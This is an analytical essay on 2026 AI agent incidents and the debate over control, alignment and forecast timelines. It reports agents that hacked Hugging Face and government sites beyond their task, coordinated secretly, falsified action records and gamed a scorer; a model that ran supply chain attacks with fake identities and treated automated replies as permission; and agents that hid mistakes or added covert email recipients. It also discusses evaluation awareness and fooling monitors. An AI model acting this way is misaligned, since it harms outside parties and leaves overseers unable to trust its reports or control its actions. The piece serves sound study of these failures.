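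OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer. The systems they reached included a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Kapoor and Narayanan mention further cases, including agents that broke the rules by communicating through an old wiki. In November, OpenAI also described the agent that had written scripts to copy email secretly.

### Were the agents doing what they were told?

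LeCun gave Forlini the simplest explanation, which is that the agents did exactly what people had asked and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Constantin reports that he also called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI companies lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, agrees that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told WVPE that switching off the safeguards was a human decision.

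LeCun is right about the sandboxes. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for a shared service and had several chances to stop the tests. It also believes the monitoring it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it wasn't using that monitoring here.

LeCun is only partly right about the agents. OpenAI had told them to use "complex attack paths" against the test's target programs, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway. LeCun's explanation fits the agent of 8 May even less well, because nobody had asked it to hack anything, only to fill in a spreadsheet. OpenAI discusses the behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The agents were doing what they'd been asked only if that means getting a good score rather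 than following the instructions.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He thinks OpenAI describes its technology as dangerous to suggest that it is powerful and deserves investment. That may explain the wording of OpenAI's announcement, but Hugging Face described the attack as autonomous before it knew OpenAI was involved. Thickstun also made this comment in July, before anyone outside had read the agents' messages.

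Jerry Kaplan's view is easier to reconcile with the evidence. He told Lehmann that people should worry about cybersecurity and product liability, not an AI uprising. The Hugging Face break-in raises both problems even if the agents had no inner life, because it was a security breach and someone has to be responsible for it.

### Security or alignment?

In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for a middle ground between two views. They wrote that security practitioners see a company that skipped basic precautions, while AI safety researchers see an alignment failure that will get worse as agents become more capable and learn to reason covertly.

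The two Princeton researchers side mainly with the security practitioners. They say that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that an extra dollar spent on control would probably do more good than one spent on alignment. But they don't think thirty-year-old security methods are enough, and they say that controlling increasingly capable agents needs new research, usable tools and organisations that adopt them. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

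Kapoor and Narayanan object to treating every rogue agent as the start of a catastrophe. They would rather identify specific dangers and defend against each. Cyberattacks have become an urgent danger because an agent can carry them out autonomously. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how quickly this ability would grow. They had given too little weight to "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be far better at some things than at others.

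Mowshowitz (2026), by contrast, argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the problem is not mostly prosaic, and complains that OpenAI thinks it is. But OpenAI's position is mixed. CyberScoop reports that the company considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

The events support both sides. Better security would have been the quickest remedy, and most of the measures were ordinary. But on 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the holes it knew about, and by 8 July the agents had found another. A sandbox protects outsiders only if engineers find its flaws before the agents do. When engineers miss a flaw, an agent can still protect outsiders by stopping once it realises it has left its task. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, at least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and declined to take part.

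Kapoor and Narayanan also see the incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis". Agents were caught behaving badly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Public anger was fierce even though the damage was small, which puts pressure on companies to improve. If that pattern continues, gradual refinement has a good chance of working.

The first half of that argument is strong. The part about hiding is weaker, because the agents were mostly hiding from an automated scorer rather than from people. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small successful falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about this always concerned the scorer. They left their plans in plain language that any human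 could read, which shows that they weren't trying to deceive their developers. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of how well they could have done so.

One of the investigators is more pessimistic in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Everyone in this dispute agrees that the incident was a warning, but they disagree about whether the next dangerous failure will be as easy to interpret.

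### A normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of a "normal accident" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In some complicated systems, small faults combine unexpectedly, so accidents will happen even if the managers do everything right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this idea to the July incident and argues that people should welcome such accidents when they can understand them.

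It compares the incident to the Morris worm of November 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself far too often, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. A few administrators who happened to know one another improvised a defence. Officials soon announced a permanent emergency response team, which started with four part-time workers. It took until about 2005 to build a wider network of such teams whose members trusted one another.

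This is probably the best historical case for trial and error in computing. An accidental failure that did limited damage prompted people to prepare for deliberate ones. But the preparation took more than fifteen years, and according to the essay itself, nobody has that long now.

The July attack can't have been both a "normal accident" and "totally preventable", as LeCun called it, and LeCun is closer to the truth. Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits how the attack began, because impossible tasks, a shared service and many persistent agents caused it together and none would have caused it alone. But the theory doesn't fit how OpenAI handled the warning signs. Managers who did everything right would have stopped the tests after the scan of 27 June, and would not have restarted them two days after discovering that agents had taken over a central service. Perrow may still be right that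 similar accidents will happen at well-run companies.

Perrow also thought society should consider redesigning or abandoning technologies whose accidents are inevitable and severe. The essay rejects this conclusion, arguing that people can decide an accident costs less than a redesign. That is reasonable for a break-in at a software company, but the people harmed by the worst accidents may not be the ones who decide.

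### Had OpenAI lost control?

Russell says that significant loss-of-control events are already happening. The UN panel's definition of loss of control covers failure to steer, constrain *or* shut down a system, so each kind of failure has to be checked separately.

OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for at least eleven days, from 8 to 19 July. It could still shut them down and did so once it understood what was happening. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models. They had missed one, which they found and stopped on 29 July. The agents are not known to have resisted any of this.

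So Russell is right under the panel's definition, although the loss was partial and temporary. That distinction matters when choosing a remedy. After the attack, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Straight Arrow. OpenAI already had that ability in July but did not know it needed to use it.

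### Which kind of science fiction?

The incidents are strong evidence that today's systems can act alone for long periods. Shea-Blymyer said the attack showed the most autonomy yet seen from a language model in cyber operations. Agents chose a real company as a target, divided up the work and kept going for days without human instructions.

The agents also did things as a group that single agents couldn't. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's results alone. A time horizon measured on one agent can therefore understate what a thousand connected agents will do.

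Safety tests on single agents have a similar limitation. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, only about 1,200 took part in the message board, or at most about 6%. But during the main attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of starting such a board, the chance that at least one does is

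$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* were, for illustration, one in 10,000, a test on 100 agents would reveal the problem about 1% of the time. A run with 20,000 agents would produce at least one such board about 86% of the time, and the other agents could then find it.

All of this happened inside computers, where language models are strongest. LeCun's claim that no robot can match an untrained ten-year-old is unaffected.

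We learn less from the incidents about whether AI systems have aims of their own. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of secret "civilizations". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the neuroscientist Anil Seth object to this language in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), though Seth agrees that the agents did unexpectedly bad things. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

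Some agents gave up their own chances to help others, and this behaviour is the hardest to explain as mere pursuit of a score. An agent that only wanted to pass its test had no obvious reason to crash its own run for strangers. Many of these agents had little to lose, since they thought the scorer would fail them anyway, but Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers". Training a model to be helpful could produce that inclination without giving the model any deep purpose. The inclination still affected what the agents did, and OpenAI had not foreseen it.

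The incidents are only weak evidence for the much larger claim that AI systems could take over. The agents had a narrow goal, misunderstood what they needed to achieve it, and stopped when their running time expired. Still, they acquired credentials, administrator accounts and outside storage because these were useful for passing a test. Muehlhauser called this a convergent instrumental goal in 2016, when it was largely theoretical. The agents also coordinated in secret, which Carlsmith thought would make a takeover harder to prevent. Both behaviors make the early steps of the takeover argument more credible, but they don't show whether any system could overpower people who were trying to stop it.

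### How well trial and error worked

The July failure was survivable. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face recovered. This was partly luck, because the agents were looking for information about a scorer and had no reason to destroy anything. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice-president of strategic futures, worries more about criminals who deliberately deploy groups of agents with better tools.

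People noticed the breach late, and Hugging Face, the victim, noticed before OpenAI, the company responsible. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise emphasises warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Individual employees had seen parts of the problem since May, but according to OpenAI's report, the importance of the message board wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for responding. Safety limits on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models also hindered the defence by preventing Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it had to use a Chinese model.

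Engineers only partly understood the cause. OpenAI cites the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and messages from other agents as causes. These explain why the attack happened in July, but not why the models were willing to cheat. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs strengthened the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address its root causes.

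Training is the most obvious possible cause. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. If agents that cheated in this way got better scores, training would have taught the model to do it again. OpenAI has since reviewed millions of past runs, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training incidents. Persistence will be difficult to remove in any case, because agents also need it to finish long, useful jobs.

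The first correction failed, much as it had with the Comet. OpenAI's repaired test environment lasted about a day, while the Comet had lasted sixteen days after its return to service. The stricter measures after 20 July stopped the agents before they caused anything worse but did not prevent the September escape.

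## Whether fixes hold in the next, more capable system

Developers replace their leading models every few months, so gradual refinement makes AI safer over time only if each fix survives in the next model or can be repeated there. In *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) express this premise as a mathematical induction. Developers start with a system they have verified to be within a safety margin and keep it there through each upgrade. If a step fails, they stop, redraw the margin and rebuild from parts they still trust. Sun and colleagues concede that this recovery might come too late, because a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible.

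The step-by-step approach works only if each fix holds in the next system, which partly depends on whether the fix is inside or outside the model. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is outside the model, so a developer can reuse it with the next one, though a more capable model may get past it. Training changes the model itself, so a developer that builds a new model from scratch has to repeat the training and can't assume it will have the same effect.

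### Fixes that worked

Safeguards against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, have improved in newer models. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). The testers had presumably become more skilled in the meantime, so the safeguards may have improved by more than that, but the testers still found a way past every system they tested.

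Models sometimes misbehave covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule, without a user provoking them as in a jailbreak. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on reducing this behaviour. They gave models written principles against acting covertly and trained them to reason from those principles before acting. Covert behaviour became much rarer in the tests but didn't disappear. The researchers doubted that the training deserved all the credit, because the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may itself have made them behave better.

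More recently, researchers have had AI systems look for the fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small, freely available models. The faults included flattery, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, wrote down a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and checked the score before trying again. It could continue for up to 48 hours.

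Each fault had three to five tests. The score on a test was the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that the training had covered:

$$c=\frac{\text{result after}-\text{result before}}{1-\text{result before}}$$

If a model stayed truthful in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, *c* would be 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so a high score on one test couldn't make up for a zero on another. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

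On a test that the agents had never seen, the best-scoring method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all the longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault. But the methods only reduced the faults, and in two runs on flattery the agents closed just 23% and 29% of the gap.

The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers whom Chen and colleagues paid for ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to the researchers. Most of them submitted one idea and had no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150.

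The researchers applied the same training to each of these larger models separately, so no fix carried over from a smaller model. Another experiment was closer to the situation developers face. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers rejected any training data that made the model more aware of being tested, which partly answers the doubt about the 2025 experiment.

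On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 4.8 is two points ahead of Sonnet 5. At Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year, that is about seven weeks of progress, so the experiment tested one small increase in capability. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers turn models into better agents.

### Research that nobody can score

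Developers hope to automate much more of alignment research than this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that doing so could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. In the paper's scenario, each generation of agents helps people estimate the chance that the next generation is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective.

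Much of that work has no clear score. For example, someone has to judge whether an experiment on a small model reveals anything about a large one, and experts are often wrong about such questions. If AI systems that do research are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain would be mainly those that reviewers miss, as Wentworth feared for RLHF. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. An agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could read the name.

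Even correct research can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of scheming was 50% before anyone read them. Each paper is certain to look reassuring if the model is harmless, and has a 50% chance of looking reassuring if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would look reassuring whenever it is false, the chance is

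$$\frac{0.1+0.9\times 0.5^{10}}{1+0.1+0.9\times 0.5^{10}}\approx 9\%$$

The shared assumption makes the risk about 90 times higher, and another hundred papers based on it would hardly help.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "ether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

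Chen and colleagues reply that reducing known faults is comparatively safe to automate because fixed tests, rather than opinion, determine whether a fix works. This is a good answer for faults that have good tests. But people chose the ten faults and the tests, and Chen and colleagues admit that some faults have no tests because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to warrant one. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than ability, since some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

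Chen and colleagues' monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and some had tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about systems more capable than people, and they accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. Developers can therefore learn from feedback now, but it is unclear whether they will learn enough before that feedback becomes unreliable.

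### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it called the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Later that month, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models that suggested otherwise. AISI gave the models a security test in a simulated environment and recorded how often they attacked targets outside the test's scope. It looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install.

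Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly identified a problem. After AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

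Astra was better than the older models in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking and they never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If OpenAI had trained Astra to check with people, the training led it to ask but did not reliably stop it from attacking without a person's approval.

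The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% doesn't necessarily mean Astra was more willing to attack, because a model completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds. If Sol had tried as often as Astra, it would have had to fail in at least 78% of its attempts. That is possible, because Astra is a much better hacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a later AISI test in which models had to take control of part of a simulated company's well-defended network. Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

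But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often overall, and some of these, such as posting comments from a fake account, don't take much skill. So the tendency to exceed instructions probably rose along with the ability. Even if only the ability rose, Sol was restrained partly by its lack of skill, and OpenAI could not carry that limit over to the next model.

AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so these rates don't apply to the product customers use. AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation. This could have biased the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it believes nothing is real, or behave better if it believes someone is watching.

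### When one fix disturbs another

OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because internal tests found it more deceptive than the original. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model misreported what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking.

The same model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thinks it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A locked folder, for instance, could be either an obstacle or a limit, so training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles may also teach it to ignore limits.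 OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model was somewhat more capable than GPT-6 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports a gain of 5.2 percentage points on a test of multi-step professional work. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. That counts in favour of gradual refinement, because OpenAI caught a model that had got worse, withheld it and released a better one.

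Similar scores on a more capable model could mean that a fix held perfectly, so Mowshowitz goes too far when he argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that they mean OpenAI is losing ground. He reasons that more capable models present a harder problem and that tests of them become more misleading. Some results did get worse. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped 6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness. OpenAI had to adjust which requests the model refuses after its resistance to jailbreaks declined, so that earlier success did not carry over automatically. Models' written reasoning has also become less dependable for monitoring them.

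In another case, a fix may have caused a new fault. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads. OpenAI suspects that this training caused the email-copying scripts it disclosed on 18 November.

KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes an incident on 17 October, during a training run. An internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. When its context filled up, the harness replaced the history of its work with a summary, a routine step called compaction. The summary was accurate, but the model began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a "colleague" had rebuilt the environment. It then wrote a program that would add a hidden recipient to an email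 about those costs.

IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists two other faults involving compaction, which OpenAI had disclosed in September. A research model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries, including some to disregard its normal constraints. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model had added instructions to hide mistakes from the user. An obvious remedy, checking summaries for bad instructions, would have found nothing wrong in October, because the summary correctly described the fitness document.

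OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the scripts. If OpenAI's suspicion is right, the monitoring caught a fault that another fix had caused. This is still a reasonable way to run a training programme, as long as the monitoring keeps working. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz writes that iteration can succeed if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but a company that only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". After several faults around compaction, OpenAI still doesn't know whether it is finding the underlying problem or only patching symptoms.

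### What a fair test would need

To test fairly whether fixes accumulate, researchers would need to apply the same measure to several generations of models, before and after each fix. They would have to count attempts separately from successes, or a model that had only become more capable could appear more willing to try. AISI's comparison of GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra comes closest to such a test, but it covers three models from one developer and does not isolate the effect of any particular fix.

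The models would also have to be unable to recognise the test. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share *a* of cases, and misbehaves at a rate *r* in the rest. The testers then measure a rate of

$$m=(1-a)\,r$$

If the old model recognises 20% of its tests and behaves well in those, testers will measure a true misbehaviour rate of 10% as 8%. If they then measure 4% in its successor, they might conclude that the fix halved the misbehaviour. The table gives the successor's true rate in three possible cases.

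| Share of tests the new model recognises | True rate of misbehaviour | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | The fix worked |
| 60% | 10% | Nothing has improved |
| 80% | 20% | The problem has doubled |

Testers can look for signs of recognition in what the model writes, but Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests silently.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had the same problem for years. Their software recognised the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers from West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them in ordinary traffic. AI developers can similarly check the records of agents doing real work. But the most dangerous situations are rare in ordinary work, and nobody can responsibly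 stage a real attack to see whether an agent joins in.

A test would also have to distinguish fixes that work better from an agent that hides its violations better. Testers can compare the agent's reports with an independent record of what it did. If both show fewer violations, the agent has probably improved. If violations disappear only from the reports, it has become worse at reporting them. This comparison would not catch an agent that waits to misbehave until nobody is keeping a record.

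No published results meet all these requirements. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 controlled for evaluation awareness but covered only one small increase in ability. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra used two released models, but the newer one was more aware of being tested. OpenAI also runs those tests itself, though it said in September that decisions about AI development should rest on evidence outsiders can examine.

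Incident reports can't show whether fixes hold in more capable systems. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Agent use was also growing, so the rate per agent may have fallen. OpenAI's disclosures are even less suitable for measuring a trend. IT-Online reports that the company gives priority to new kinds of fault and to findings that challenge its assumptions, so a fix that held for three generations would probably never appear in its disclosures.

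Repeating old tests also misses faults that no earlier model had. AISI based its simulations on previous incidents and calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent, unsolved problem. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict each generation's faults from what developers knew about the one before. Developers could try this on past models, since they already know many of those models' faults.

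## How forecasters judge the timing

Hardly anyone has forecast when AI systems will act dangerously on their own. A forecasting question needs an outcome that somebody can check, and researchers have no agreed test for dangerous autonomy. Forecasters use proxies instead, such as the date when AI will match human professionals, replace a company's programmers or cause a disaster. Any of these could come years before or after the danger. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while AI was still far from doing most office jobs.

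### What the surveys ask

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from 20 April to 11 May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

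The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held all these median views would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s.

Two questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have attracted the most attention. One is about when "weakly general AI" will arrive, meaning a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to and learn an old Atari game. The other is about the "first general AI system", which must pass a much harder Turing test and also assemble a complicated model car. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put weakly general AI in August 2028, and about 1,900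 put the first general AI system in October 2032.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts concern AI research itself. Its August report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. By August, both dates were slightly earlier still.

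Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. This is one insider's judgement, but it concerns a step that would take people out of the process of correcting AI systems.

The largest and oldest of the surveys dates from autumn 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They answered before anyone had measured an AI system's time horizon and before coding agents were common products.

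### One person, two dates

In the spring 2026 survey, the institute also asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The same experts' median forecast for the other milestone was 2050.

The forecasters' two estimates are consistent, because a system could write software reliably for a day and still be a poor judge, therapist or diplomat. The AGI definition requires it to do all these jobs at a limited cost, and most of the panel must agree that it does. A newspaper could accurately report that experts expect highly capable AI in four years or in twenty-four, depending on which definition it used.

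For safety, the eight-hour question is probably the better proxy, because an agent doesn't need to be a good therapist to break into a company's computers. But like any time horizon, it measures only an agent's ability.

The AI Impacts survey has a larger gap between forecasts, and it is harder to defend. Some respondents, chosen at random, forecast when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, while others forecast when machines could do every task. The combined forecast for occupations gave even odds by 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Yet a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, because occupations are made up of tasks. The gap caused by the wording is larger than most of the disagreements between optimists and pessimists.

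Some forecasts give the date when a system will exist, and others the date when people will use it. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, readers discuss a forecast that gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The forecaster also gives a 50% chance to a scenario in which AI does half of such work less than ten years later. One reader concluded that he should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. That doesn't follow, because companies could spend most of the decade reorganising, as factory owners did with electricity.

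Forecasts of harm seem to address the danger more directly, but their definitions vary just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts and superforecasters in May and June about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. If it happens, both groups thought there was a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. The experts' figures imply an overall chance of roughly 15% by 2031.

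An MIT study of 272 experts seems far more alarming. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. They surely aren't independent, but the definition of catastrophe explains more of the difference between the two studies. The MIT experts could count civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, and their list of risks included inequality and environmental harm. Neither study separates accidents with autonomous agents from harm that people cause deliberately.

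### Extending a trend

The panels let each member choose a method. The AI Futures Project publishes its own, which belongs to an old tradition of estimating how much computing power a machine would need to match a person. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the tradition to researchers who counted the operations per second in a human brain. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-like system, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median of 2050.

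The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power an automated coder would take. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed two serious weaknesses of this method. Nobody knows which time horizon would make human programmers unnecessary, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about how much the growth in time horizons will speed up, which can lead to vastly different forecast dates.

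They now prefer to extend the trend in coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the rest doubles. If uplift today is *u*, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and the doubling time is *d*, the remaining time is

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, that an automated coder would make them 33 times as fast, and that the excess over 1 doubles every six months. The excess has to grow from 0.5 to 32, which is six doublings and takes three years. If today's speedup were actually only 1.25 times, the wait would be six months longer. If the doubling time were actually a year, the wait would be three years longer, so an error in the doubling time changes the forecast much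 more. In the full model, as the AI Futures Project explains, the doubling time also gets shorter as AI takes over more of the coding.

Their other new method uses AI companies' revenue. In a LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter had suggested that revenue would be informative if AI coding tools were about to earn more than all software engineers combined. Revenue has the advantage that customers rarely keep paying for tools that don't help them, whereas programmers may overestimate how much AI speeds them up. But revenue also depends on prices and how fast companies adopt the tools.

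### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts within a week. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Roughly, they mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

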